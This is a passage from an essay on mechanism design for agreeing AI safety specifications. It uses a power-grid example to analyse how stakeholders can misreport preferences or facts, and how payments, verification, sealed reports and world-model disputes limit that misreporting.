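| Social welfare | 6.94 | 4.68 | 4.00 |

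Without payments, claiming eight members would more than triple the group's value and reduce social welfare by about a third. These figures are a useful measure of the temptation to lie. The simulation is weak evidence that real groups would be honest, because it included no real groups and the proof already guarantees that, with payments, lying can't benefit a group in such a simulation.

In another of their simulations, a group that exaggerated ten times as much lost about 77 times as much, so the loss from a slight exaggeration is tiny. A group that habitually inflates its figures a little would hardly notice the penalty.

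Errors in practice can also let a group gain by lying. If noise changes each score by at most ε, a group with $w_i$ members can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$. Calculating the payments also takes a lot of compute, because the company has to train one additional model for each group to see what the others would have had without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra training but gives up the strict guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the additional training runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the company paying the groups.

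Much of the related work deals with advertising. In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024), advertisers report how much they value possible replies from a chatbot, and payments make honest reports optimal. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) computes such payments while the reply is being written, one word fragment at a time. The welfare loss is at most β times the logarithm of the number of advertisers, where β is a setting the designer can make small. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) works out when the payments would need a subsidy if the search finds only a nearly optimal reply. Advertisers are an easy case because they expect to pay for influence and can advertise elsewhere.

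*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) is closer to what a safety process needs because it extends VCG payments to participants who only compare options instead of assigning them numbers. A hospital might find it much easier to say that it prefers C to A than that the difference is worth 6.

### Where the money goes

The authority can't simply return the hospital's payment of 2 to the three stakeholders, because doing so could reward misreporting. If it split the money equally, the operator could report 13 for A instead of 10. C would still win, by 15 to 14, but the hospital's payment would rise from 2 to 5 and the operator's share from 0.67 to 1.67. Even without a refund, the operator could raise the hospital's payment this way at no cost to itself, and might do so if the two were on bad terms.

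According to the Green–Laffont theorem, as Csóka restates it, no rule can in general make honesty a dominant strategy, always select the best policy, and have payments that add up to zero. The money therefore has to go to an outsider, such as the national treasury, which leaves the three stakeholders with 13 of the 15 that C is worth. This isn't necessarily a loss to society, because the treasury may spend the 2 well. But the authority that draws up the menu profits from disagreement if it also keeps the money.

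In 1979, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed how to keep all payments within the group by accepting a weaker guarantee of honesty. Under their scheme, a stakeholder receives or pays an amount equal to the expected effect of its report on the others, given everyone's prior beliefs, rather than the actual effect.

Csóka works through an example that we can apply to three districts deciding whether to build a shared backup line. The line is worth 10 or −6 to each district, with equal probability, and the authority builds it if the reported values add up to more than zero. In advance, any two districts can expect 6 between them. If the third reports 10, their expectation rises to 7, so the third district earns 1. If it reports −6, their expectation falls to 5, and it owes 1. The other two cover each district's amount in equal shares, which gives these results:

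| Reports | Line built? | Payments received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −6, −6, −6 | No | 0, 0, 0 |
| −6, −6, 10 | No | −1, −1, 2 |
| −6, 10, 10 | Yes | −2, 1, 1 |
| 10, 10, 10 | Yes | 0, 0, 0 |

The payments always add up to zero. If the other districts are honest, a district that dislikes the line does 1 worse on average by claiming to like it. But if it knows that both neighbours also dislike the line, it knows the authority won't build it whatever the district says, and claiming to like the line earns the district 2. The scheme is therefore only Bayesian incentive compatible, and a poor fit for organisations that have negotiated with one another for years.

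### Getting everyone to take part

A district that dislikes the backup line can expect to lose 2.5 under this scheme even if everybody is honest. If it could stay out and keep what it has, it would. The Clarke version of VCG does better, because nobody with non-negative values can end up below zero. But zero may be the wrong comparison. If the hospital had an existing supply contract worth 5 to it, it would refuse to give up that contract for the 4 it nets from C.

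The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no scheme can fully solve this. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know privately what a good is worth to them, when nobody else can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. No mechanism can make them trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does, keep both sides willing to take part, and do without outside money, even if honesty only has to be each side's best strategy on average.

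Ng and colleagues show that when VCG handles such a trade, the Clarke payments do not depend on who owned the good at the start. Suppose the hospital wants some reserve capacity that the operator owns, and the capacity is worth 9 to the hospital and 6 to the operator. Under the Clarke payments, the operator gives up the capacity and receives nothing. If the capacity were worth more to the operator than to the hospital, the operator would have to pay 9 to keep it. The authority can correct this by charging nothing when there is no trade. When there is a trade, the hospital then pays 6 and the operator receives 9, so the authority has to provide the other 3.

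A government could avoid the problem by making participation compulsory, for instance as a condition of the operator's licence. Compulsion is harder to justify for residents, who haven't applied for a licence.

### Collusion

VCG makes lying alone unprofitable, but two stakeholders can profit by lying together. Suppose the operator and the residents each claim that A is worth 50, so A wins with a total of 100. A would still win with only one of these claims, so neither party appears to have changed the outcome, and neither pays. The operator then makes a side payment of 5 to the residents.

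| | Honest reports | Both claim 50 for A | After the side payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Hospital | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Residents | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Authority's revenue | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | **11** | **11** |

Both colluders end up 1 better off than with honest reports. The hospital loses everything, and social welfare falls from 15 to 11.

*Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) acknowledges that VCG mechanisms are prone to group manipulation, but argues that a coalition won't last if honesty is the only best response for each member, because the members can't trust one another. That condition holds for the paper's own mechanism for dividing a budget, but not in the grid example. Once the operator has claimed 50 for A, A still wins if the residents report honestly. They could outbid the operator to get C, but they would have to pay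 40 for a policy worth 5 to them, so they gain nothing by breaking their promise. Once the residents have claimed 50, the operator gets A for free whether it exaggerates or not.

*Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that collusion seriously damages VCG auctions only when the coalition is large. This result is less reassuring for a group of three stakeholders, because any two form a majority.

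A stakeholder can also collude by bidding under a second identity. If the hospital registers a patients' association that it controls, and both claim 20 for B, B wins and neither pays. The hospital then has 9 instead of 4. *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018), which studies electricity markets, warns that VCG is vulnerable to both this and ordinary collusion. It adds that no mechanism can stop every coalition, since all the bidders could inflate their prices together. The millions of invented commenters in the net neutrality consultation suggest that an authority would have to check identities carefully.

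The expected-payment scheme is no safer from collusion. If one district likes the backup line and another dislikes it, both can claim to like it. Their combined gain is 5 if the third district dislikes the line and 1 if the third district likes it.

Csóka proposes a different scheme to prevent this. The authority considers the reports one at a time. Whenever a report changes what another district can expect, the reporting district settles the difference with that district directly. In the backup-line example, a version that averages over all possible orders of the reports guarantees every honest district an expected 3, whatever the others do. The three districts together can never expect more than 9, so a coalition has nothing to gain if the districts outside it are honest.

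This protection depends on everyone's values being independent and on the authority knowing the odds of each value. For a grid, the hospital and the residents may both care about a reserve because they fear the same storms, and nobody has reliable odds for what three particular organisations want. The guarantee of 3 also applies only before a district learns its own value. A district that already knows it dislikes the line can still expect to lose 2.5.

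### Wealth and the price of safety

A unit of money is worth more to some people than to others, which the calculations so far don't account for. The residents may value C at 5 because that is all they can afford, while the operator's 10 for A comes out of a large company's profits. A rule that maximises total willingness to pay will then favour the operator's convenience over needs that are just as urgent but less well funded.

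Tight budgets also undermine honesty. If B were worth 30 to the hospital, it could report honestly and get B at a price of 9. But if it had only 3 to spend, it would have to understate its needs and settle for C at a price of 2. The authority could partly correct for wealth by multiplying poorer stakeholders' values by a fixed weight and dividing their payments by the same weight, which keeps honesty a dominant strategy. But it would have to set the weights before seeing any reports, and stakeholders would then have a reason to appear poorer than they are.

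Some people will object to the payments whatever the budgets are. When everyone is honest, only the hospital pays, and it pays to avoid a policy that is worthless to it. This reverses the usual principle that those who create a danger should pay for it. If A put patients' lives at risk, many people would say the hospital had a right to be spared it.

The authority can build such a right into the payments by measuring each party's effect against a guaranteed policy instead of against a world without that party. Suppose C is guaranteed. With the original values, C wins and nobody pays. If A is really worth 20 to the operator, A wins, and the operator pays 10 for the loss it causes. But under the same formula the hospital receives 12 and the residents receive 10, so the authority has to add 12 of its own money. Respecting existing rights also required a subsidy when the hospital bought capacity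 from the operator.

Compensation may not settle the moral question either. The hospital would receive the 12, but its patients would bear the risk, and money cannot compensate a patient who dies in an outage. The argument for pricing is that every specification trades safety against cost, so a committee that refuses to name a price still sets one implicitly. This argument is fair for small differences between policies that are all reasonably safe, but much less convincing when one side's loss is death or serious injury.

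A sensible compromise is to set a minimum level of safety first and use payments only to choose between policies that meet it. The three grid policies have all passed verification, so in principle they already meet such a minimum. However, somebody has to set the minimum, and stakeholders who expect to pay for any further safety have a strong reason to exaggerate the minimum they need.

### Credits instead of money

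An authority could reduce the influence of wealth by giving every stakeholder the same number of credits, which they can spend on influence but can't sell. Stakeholders would then make their VCG payments in credits. This would still discourage exaggeration, because a stakeholder who spends heavily on one decision has fewer credits left for the others.

That cost disappears when there is only one decision. In the grid example, the operator could claim 15 for A, pay 10 credits and lose nothing it cares about. It would gain 6, as it did under the plain sum. Credits with no other use aren't real payments, so Gibbard's theorem applies in full. The last decision in a series has the same weakness, because leftover credits are worthless.

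Long series of decisions are more promising. Csóka reports that a version of his scheme works without money, and that the remaining incentive to misreport, averaged over all decisions, shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. This might suit an AI system that makes thousands of similar choices a year, but a specification that the authority revises every few years involves far too few decisions for the errors to average out.

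Even over a long series of decisions, equal credits don't give equal protection. A hospital for which every decision is urgent will run out, while an operator that cares about only one issue can save all its credits for it. How many credits a stakeholder should spend today also depends on what the others will want later, so whether honest reporting is its best strategy now depends on what they do. A ban on selling credits is hard to enforce, because two organisations can trade support on different decisions without transferring anything. And if every registered stakeholder receives the same budget, an organisation can double its own by registering a subsidiary.

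## What a shared world model changes

Payments make stakeholders bear the cost of exaggerating. An authority with a world model can also check some of what they say. This makes lying about facts harder and leaves fewer believable lies about preferences. But a stakeholder who can run the same model can work out how far to exaggerate, which makes a lie more profitable and harder to spot. Stakeholders also have a reason to fight over what goes into the model.

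### Facts and weights

The authority can test a prediction such as "A larger reserve would double our costs" by running the model with each reserve and comparing the costs of fuel, staff and maintenance. No run of the model can confirm or refute "We weigh outages ten times as heavily as you assume", because that is a claim about priorities rather than a prediction.

Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), in *Costly verification in collective decisions*, make a similar distinction between preferences and facts. Mechanism design usually assumes that the only way to learn private information is to reward people for revealing it. That assumption suits preferences, but private information often consists of hard facts that an outsider could discover at a cost. Their examples include the European Commission, which requires merging companies to make their claimed efficiency gains verifiable, and Sweden, where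 a drug company that wants a subsidy has to document its claims.

A world model can also constrain claims about preferences by tying them to predicted events. Suppose everyone agrees that the hospital cares only about hours without power, and the model predicts 10 hours a year under policy A, 1 under B and 4 under C. If the hospital loses 1 unit of value for each hour without power, its values relative to A are 0, 9 and 6, as in the original grid table. If the policy with the highest plain sum of reported values is chosen, the hospital could get B chosen by raising its reported value for B from 9 to just over 13 and keeping its other reports the same. But the model predicts that B saves nine hours and C saves six, so the report contradicts the model by valuing B at more than one and a half times as much as C.

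The hospital can still lie about what an hour is worth:

| Claimed cost of an hour | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (honest) | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| 2 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| 3 | 11 | 29 | 27 |
| 10 | 11 | 92 | 69 |

It now has to more than double its figures to win B, whereas exaggerating them by about 45% was enough before. But nobody can use the model to show that an hour costs the hospital 1 unit rather than 3.

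A shared world model constrains the parties unequally. Most of what the operator gains from A is money, so an auditor can compare a claimed value of 15 with the fuel savings the model predicts. A hospital whose losses are pain and danger has more room to exaggerate. It is also worse off when it's honest, because it can't prove that its losses are large.

### What consistency tests miss

An authority might ask many overlapping questions and look for contradictions. This catches careless liars, but not a stakeholder who picks a false set of utilities in advance and answers every question as if they were true. An honest stakeholder with those utilities would give the same answers. A test uses only these answers, so any test that passes every honest stakeholder must also pass this liar, provided the false utilities are admissible (the authority accepts that somebody could honestly have them).

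The procedure of Choo and colleagues shows the difference between careful and careless lies. In their example, stakeholder 2 can fake a threshold of 0.80 by insisting on 75% of $s_2$ in a mixture with $s_1$ and 60% in a mixture with $s_3$. A suspicious developer could then offer a lottery with 10% on $s_1$, 70% on $s_2$ and 20% on $s_3$. This is a mixture of lotteries that stakeholder 2 has already accepted, so rejecting it would contradict those earlier answers. A stakeholder who is improvising might reject it because the share of $s_2$ has dropped below 75%. One who settled on 0.80 beforehand would calculate that the lottery is worth 0.82 and accept.

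Honest stakeholders also contradict themselves, especially near their limits, while a stakeholder with good software can always avoid contradictions, even when lying. Failing a consistency test is therefore weak evidence of lying, and frequent testing might mostly embarrass honest stakeholders who have no technical staff.

Evidence from outside the questionnaire would probably be more useful. Suppose the hospital recently declined to pay 4 units a year for a generator that would have prevented five hours of outages. It is then hard to believe that each hour costs it 10 units. But the hospital could reply that it didn't have the money.

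### When only some lies are possible

Inspectors can often rule out large lies but not small ones. Economists call this partial verification, and Green and Laffont (1986) were the first to study it, in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. In their model, the truth about a stakeholder limits which statements it can make.

They mainly asked whether the revelation principle still holds, so that an authority can consider only rules under which everyone reports truthfully. The answer depends on what they called the nested range condition: if a stakeholder of type 1 can pose as type 2, and type 2 can pose as type 3, then type 1 must also be able to pose as type 3. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) repeats their example of what goes wrong without this condition. Here is that example with backup generators. Every hospital wants a priority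 connection to the grid, and the authority wants to give one to any hospital whose generators last 24 hours or less.

| Generators really last | Hospital can claim | Authority wants to give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 hours | 48 or 24 | Ordinary connection |
| 24 hours | 24 or 12 | Priority connection |
| 12 hours | 12 | Priority connection |

Suppose the authority gives priority only to hospitals that claim 12 hours. The 48-hour hospital can't make that claim, so it gets an ordinary connection. The 24-hour hospital claims 12 and gets priority. Every hospital ends up with the right connection, but only because the 24-hour hospital lies. If the authority also gave priority to hospitals that claim 24 hours, so that the 24-hour hospital didn't need to lie, the 48-hour hospital would claim 24.

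A safety specification needs true reports as well as the right connection, because the false figure of 12 hours might end up in the world model. Strausz fixes this by separating the claim from the evidence. Each hospital reports how long its generators last, and the rule determines which inspection it must then pass. A hospital that reports 24 hours must pass the inspection for 12. A 24-hour hospital can pass it but a 48-hour hospital can't, so all three types can tell the truth and get the right connection.

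The nested range condition probably fails for many tests of physical facts. If a test misses any error smaller than its margin, a stakeholder can misreport by a small amount undetected, but the test may catch a misreport twice as large. Singh and Wittman (2001) also suggest that the condition may be too restrictive. They find that partial verification combined with payments may allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller, which Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem often rules out when there is no verification.

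Test results can also depend on chance, as when a worn generator happens to start on the day of the inspection. In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel model tests that a stakeholder passes with a probability determined by the truth. As the tests improve, the best outcome for the mechanism's operator moves smoothly from the best possible without verification to the best possible with full information.

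### Checking only the claims that matter

An authority that checked everything might spend more time and money than the information is worth. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) works out the cheapest way to keep people honest when several of them want one indivisible item and nobody can pay for it. Each applicant alone knows how much good the item would do in their hands.

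Suppose three hospitals want the authority's only mobile battery, and a check costs 1. The authority names North as the favoured hospital in advance and sets a threshold of 5. If both other hospitals report benefits that are below 5 after subtracting the cost of a check, North gets the battery and the authority checks nobody. Otherwise, the authority checks the hospital that reported the highest benefit of the three, and gives it the battery only if the check confirms its report.

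The other two hospitals can win only by passing a check, so they gain nothing by lying. North can win without a check, but only when the others report little benefit, which its own report cannot influence. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal mechanism is essentially a random choice among optimal mechanisms of this kind. The favoured applicant tends to be one with a high expected benefit, little uncertainty about it, or a high cost of checking. The last criterion could encourage hospitals to make themselves hard to inspect.

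A specification applies to everyone, so choosing one is a collective decision. Erlanson and Kleiner extend the approach to collective decisions between a new policy and the status quo. In their optimal rule, each party can cast a bare vote, which has a fixed weight, or make a specific claim about what is at stake. A claim counts for its stated size minus the cost of checking it. The authority adopts the new policy if the weighted total is positive. It checks a claim only if the claim is decisive, meaning the party would have lost with a bare vote. If the check exposes a lie, the authority does the opposite of what the liar wants.

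Suppose the grid runs on policy C and the operator proposes a switch to A. The operator would gain 6 from the switch, the hospital would lose 6, and the residents would lose 4. Let a bare vote count for 3 and a check count as a loss of 1, and assume for now that the authority can check everyone's claims. The residents do no better with a claim than with a bare vote, so they just vote.

| | Honest reports | Operator claims 11 | Operator would really gain 16 |
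| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Hospital | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Residents | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **Total** | **−3** | **2** | **7** |
| Authority checks | nobody | the operator | the operator |
| Result | C stays | C stays | A replaces C |

The operator's claim of 11 corresponds to saying that A is worth 15 to it, the lie that worked under the plain sum. Here that lie triggers a check, and the authority keeps C. If A really were worth 20 to the operator, the check would confirm its claim and the authority would switch to A. The operator loses nothing by reporting honestly, even if it knows what the other two have reported. A false claim can change the result only if it is decisive, and then the check exposes it and the operator gets the same result as if it had reported honestly.

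A plain vote between two policies is already strategyproof. Checks add a truthful way to count how much each party has at stake, but the rule still makes some mistakes. If the operator's true gain were 9.5, the weighted total would be 0.5 and the authority would switch, even though switching would leave the three parties 0.5 worse off overall. Erlanson and Kleiner show that the best rule accepts such errors to reduce checking. For two parties, they give a formula for the weight of a bare vote. If a supporter's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the weight is about 3.5 when a check costs 1 and 4.3 when it costs 2, so a higher checking cost leads to more bare votes and fewer claims.

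Some false claims will go unchecked. If the others reported honestly, the hospital could claim a loss of 20 and nobody would investigate, because C would have stayed anyway. This doesn't harm the decision, but the authority shouldn't copy the unchecked figure into the world model or use it in the next negotiation.

### Where checking falls short

The rule gives much less protection to a party whose losses nobody can check, because such a party can only cast a bare vote. Suppose the authority sets the weight of the hospital's vote at 5, the average loss it expects, but the hospital's real loss from A is 30. If the operator's real gain is 11, its claim counts for 10 and passes the check. The total is 10 − 5 − 3 = 2, so the authority switches to A, and the three parties together lose 23. A better world model would help the operator prove its gain, but not help the hospital prove how much an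 outage matters.

Checks can also fail. Erlanson and Kleiner consider one that catches a lie with probability *p* and otherwise repeats the party's claim. This limits how much influence a claim can have. If the check catches half of all lies, the strongest claim can give a supporter at most twice the chance of getting its way that the weakest claim does. The authority also has to check some claims that aren't decisive. Otherwise a party could gain by exaggerating and, if caught, be no worse off than if it had been honest. With such imperfect checks, honesty is best only on average. A faulty world model could be worse than the checks they study, because it might contradict a true claim.

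Their main result covers only a choice between two options. For a quantity, such as the size of a reserve, they solve the problem only for a single party, whose claims the authority should check at random. They found a full analysis with several parties too difficult.

The authority must also keep its promise to check. If the rule works, the checks find no lies, and the money spent on them starts to look wasted. Automated checks against a world model might make this promise easier to keep, since each extra run costs little.

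Sometimes the facts come out only after the decision. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) studies a prize whose winner faces a limited penalty for a false claim. With many applicants, the best rule draws the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and some of those below it. Even the strongest claim wins only a place in the draw, so a limited penalty can be enough to deter lying.

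### How a liar can use the verifier

A verifier open to everyone lets stakeholders see what effect each possible report would have, which they cannot do in most negotiations.

Suppose the authority adopts the cheapest policy that the verifier can certify. Under the model, the yearly chance that the hospital loses power is 1 in 12,000 with policy A, 1 in 30,000 with C and 1 in 200,000 with B. The hospital's real limit is 1 in 10,000, so an honest report leads to A, which gives the hospital nothing beyond the minimum safety it needs. If the hospital can rerun the verifier with different limits, it soon learns that 1 in 15,000 rules out A and that 1 in 50,000 leaves only B. It can then get B by asking for 1 in 50,000, which sounds reasonable. Without the verifier, it might have asked for 1 in a million, and no policy would have passed.

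When the operator and the hospital bargain over lotteries under Nash's rule, a modest exaggeration helps the operator but a large one hurts it. The operator's expected value rises from 5.0 when it honestly reports 10 for A to nearly 5.4 when it claims just under 12, then drops to about 4.9 for higher claims. An operator that can test claims against the hospital's actual report needs about seven tries to locate the drop to within 0.1, wherever it falls between 10 and 20.

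In both cases the verifier makes the best lie more profitable and, because the lie is smaller, harder to detect. A log of queries would help a little. If the hospital tested forty limits between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 and then announced one that barely excludes C, an auditor would have reason to ask questions. But honest stakeholders also explore their options, and a well-funded stakeholder could avoid the log by running its own copy of the model.

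### Making lies hard to compute

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested accepting that useful lies exist and making them hard to find. They constructed a voting rule under which finding a useful lie is NP-hard, meaning that no known method finds one quickly in every case. Bartholdi and Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable vote, which several countries use in elections.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, point out that this defence is weak because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A rule can be hard to manipulate in rare cases and easy in typical ones. They asked how often a lie succeeds when every voter's ranking is random and one voter replaces theirs with another random ranking. Let ε be the smallest share of cases in which the result would have to change to turn the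 rule into a dictatorship or a choice between only two options. With three options, the voters' chances of success add up to at least a constant times $\varepsilon^6$, however many voters there are.

Suppose the three stakeholders each vote for one policy and B wins ties. In 36 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, at least one stakeholder can gain by lying. A randomly chosen stakeholder who submits a random ranking gains about 2.5% of the time, but no stakeholder would lie at random when it can try all six possible rankings.

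Finding a profitable lie could be computationally hard when there are many options, as there are when a specification sets twenty numerical limits. But *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) concludes that, for rules that treat all options alike, computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". Friedgut and colleagues explain that a single voter can find a profitable lie efficiently with black-box access to such a rule, which means the voter can submit reports and see the results. An open verifier that also shows which policy would win gives stakeholders this kind of access.

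A safety process would seldom treat all options alike. It might exclude policies that fail verification, or settle ties in favour of the stricter policy. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) extends the result to rules like these, such as those for a search engine in child-safe mode, which must never rank an adult page first. It also shows that a liar doesn't have to search widely, because randomly reordering four neighbouring options in an honest ranking succeeds often enough to matter in theory.

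In practice their guarantee is tiny. With *n* voters and *k* options, at least this share of all combinations of rankings lets somebody gain by lying:

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\,n^{67}\,k^{166}}.$$

For three stakeholders and three policies, this is less than 1 in $10^{150}$, while the true share in the example above was one in six. Mossel and Rácz wanted to show that the share can't shrink exponentially as voters and options are added, and did not try to find the best possible figure.

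These theorems don't show that every party can manipulate every process. They assume that rankings are random and independent, but those of a hospital and a grid operator are not. Friedgut and colleagues add that most voters might still have no useful lie, or no quick way to find one. Complexity may therefore partly protect a process with many limits. An open verifier removes much of this protection because it calculates what each policy would do, which would otherwise be a liar's hardest task.

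### Open and sealed reports

The authority could keep the reports sealed until everyone has submitted one. The bargaining example shows roughly how much this helps. Suppose C is worth either 5.5 or 6.5 to the hospital, with equal probability, and everything else stays the same. The hospital reports honestly, and the operator looks for its best lie.

| What the operator does | Its claim for A | Its average value |
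| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports honestly | 10 | 5.00 |
| Lies, knowing only the odds | just under 14.4 | 5.23 |
| Lies, having seen the hospital's report | just under 10.3 or 14.4 | 5.35 |

Sealing the hospital's report removes about a third of the operator's gain from lying. The remaining gain is large because the operator loses little by guessing wrong here. If a wrong guess left the operator with no agreement, it would have more reason to be careful.

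The value of secrecy depends on the mechanism. Under a strategyproof rule, stakeholders can't gain by lying even if they see the other reports, and the same is true of Erlanson and Kleiner's rule when checks are perfect. The authority could then publish everything, as long as the stakeholders can't collude. A rule that is only Bayesian incentive compatible relies on secrecy. Under the expected-payment scheme for the backup line, for example, a district gained by lying once it knew that both its neighbours disliked the line.

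The authority could also restrict what stakeholders may ask. It could answer questions that help the hospital find out what it wants, such as "How often would we lose power under C?", and refuse those that mainly help it misreport, such as "Which policy would win if we asked for 1 in 50,000?" A stakeholder who knows the rule and the other reports can answer the second kind without the authority's help, so this restriction works only if the reports are sealed too. Gradual procedures also leak information. In Choo and colleagues' algorithm, for example, each proposed lottery reflects the limits already learned from other stakeholders.

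Sealing the reports reduces transparency. The public can't see whether the specification follows from the reports, and stakeholders can't correct one another's mistakes. For example, the operator's engineers may be the only people outside the hospital who know that its generators last longer than it claims. Stakeholders also can't change their minds after hearing each other's reasons, which is a main purpose of deliberation.

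A reasonable compromise would be to publish factual claims immediately, so that rivals can challenge them, and to seal weights and thresholds until the decision. The authority could then publish the sealed values so that anyone could rerun the calculation. This would work less well if the authority revised the specification every few years, since the old reports would help everyone guess the new ones. Cryptographic proofs might eventually show that a policy follows from sealed reports without revealing them, and one of the six teams ARIA funded is working on privacy-preserving verification.

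### Disputes about the model

If the authority checks claims against the model, the most valuable lie may be one that gets into the model, because later checks will then confirm it.

Parties can slant a model without stating a false number. Suppose the hospital has two supply lines, and each fails in one year out of 100. If the failures are independent, the probability that both lines fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this kind of calculation as a standard way to estimate the safety of redundant components. But if both lines cross the same river, one flood could destroy both, and the probability could be close to 1 in 100. An operator that wants a cheap policy can get the lower estimate by leaving the flood out of the model.

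Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. This makes the omission a violation, but it also gives cautious parties a way to block policies. If the authority uses a set of world models and a policy must pass in every one, anyone who can add a model has a veto. Without misstating its preferences, the hospital could accept A's estimated risk of 1 in 12,000, propose an additional model with severe storms in which the risk is 1 in 6,000, and rule out A under a limit of 1 in 10,000.

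Giving each model a probability replaces the veto with a dispute over the probabilities. If the storm model has probability *w*, the overall risk under A is $(1+w)/12{,}000$, which stays within the limit only if *w* is at most 20%. The operator will argue for 10% and the hospital for 40%, and both may find experts who agree with them. The authority could take the median of several estimates to limit the effect of any extreme one. But the parties care about which policy wins, so the median may reflect a political compromise more than the evidence.

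Claims about rare disasters are factual but almost impossible to test. Suppose the operator says that a certain failure happens once in 10,000 years, when it actually happens once in 5,000. A century of records would have a 99% chance of containing no such failure if the operator were right, and a 98% chance if the true rate were once in 5,000 years. Data on individual components can help, but somebody still has to decide how to combine them, which requires assumptions about shared causes of failure. A safety specification depends heavily on rare events, so some of the most important facts are nearly as hard to check as preferences.

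The authority can at least use the verifier to find which disputes affect the choice of policy, by replacing each contested number with a neutral default and checking whether a different policy wins. If the policy changes with the storm probability but not with the price of fuel, the money for independent experts should go to estimating the storm probability. This test borrows Erlanson and Kleiner's idea of checking only decisive claims, though their guarantee of honesty doesn't hold when no check can reveal the truth.

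It may also help if the parties agree on the model before anyone lists the policies, because they will find it harder to tell which assumptions favour them. But a grid operator will still know that a low failure rate means a smaller reserve. The authority will also have to update the model as equipment and weather change, and by then everyone will know which numbers determine the outcome.
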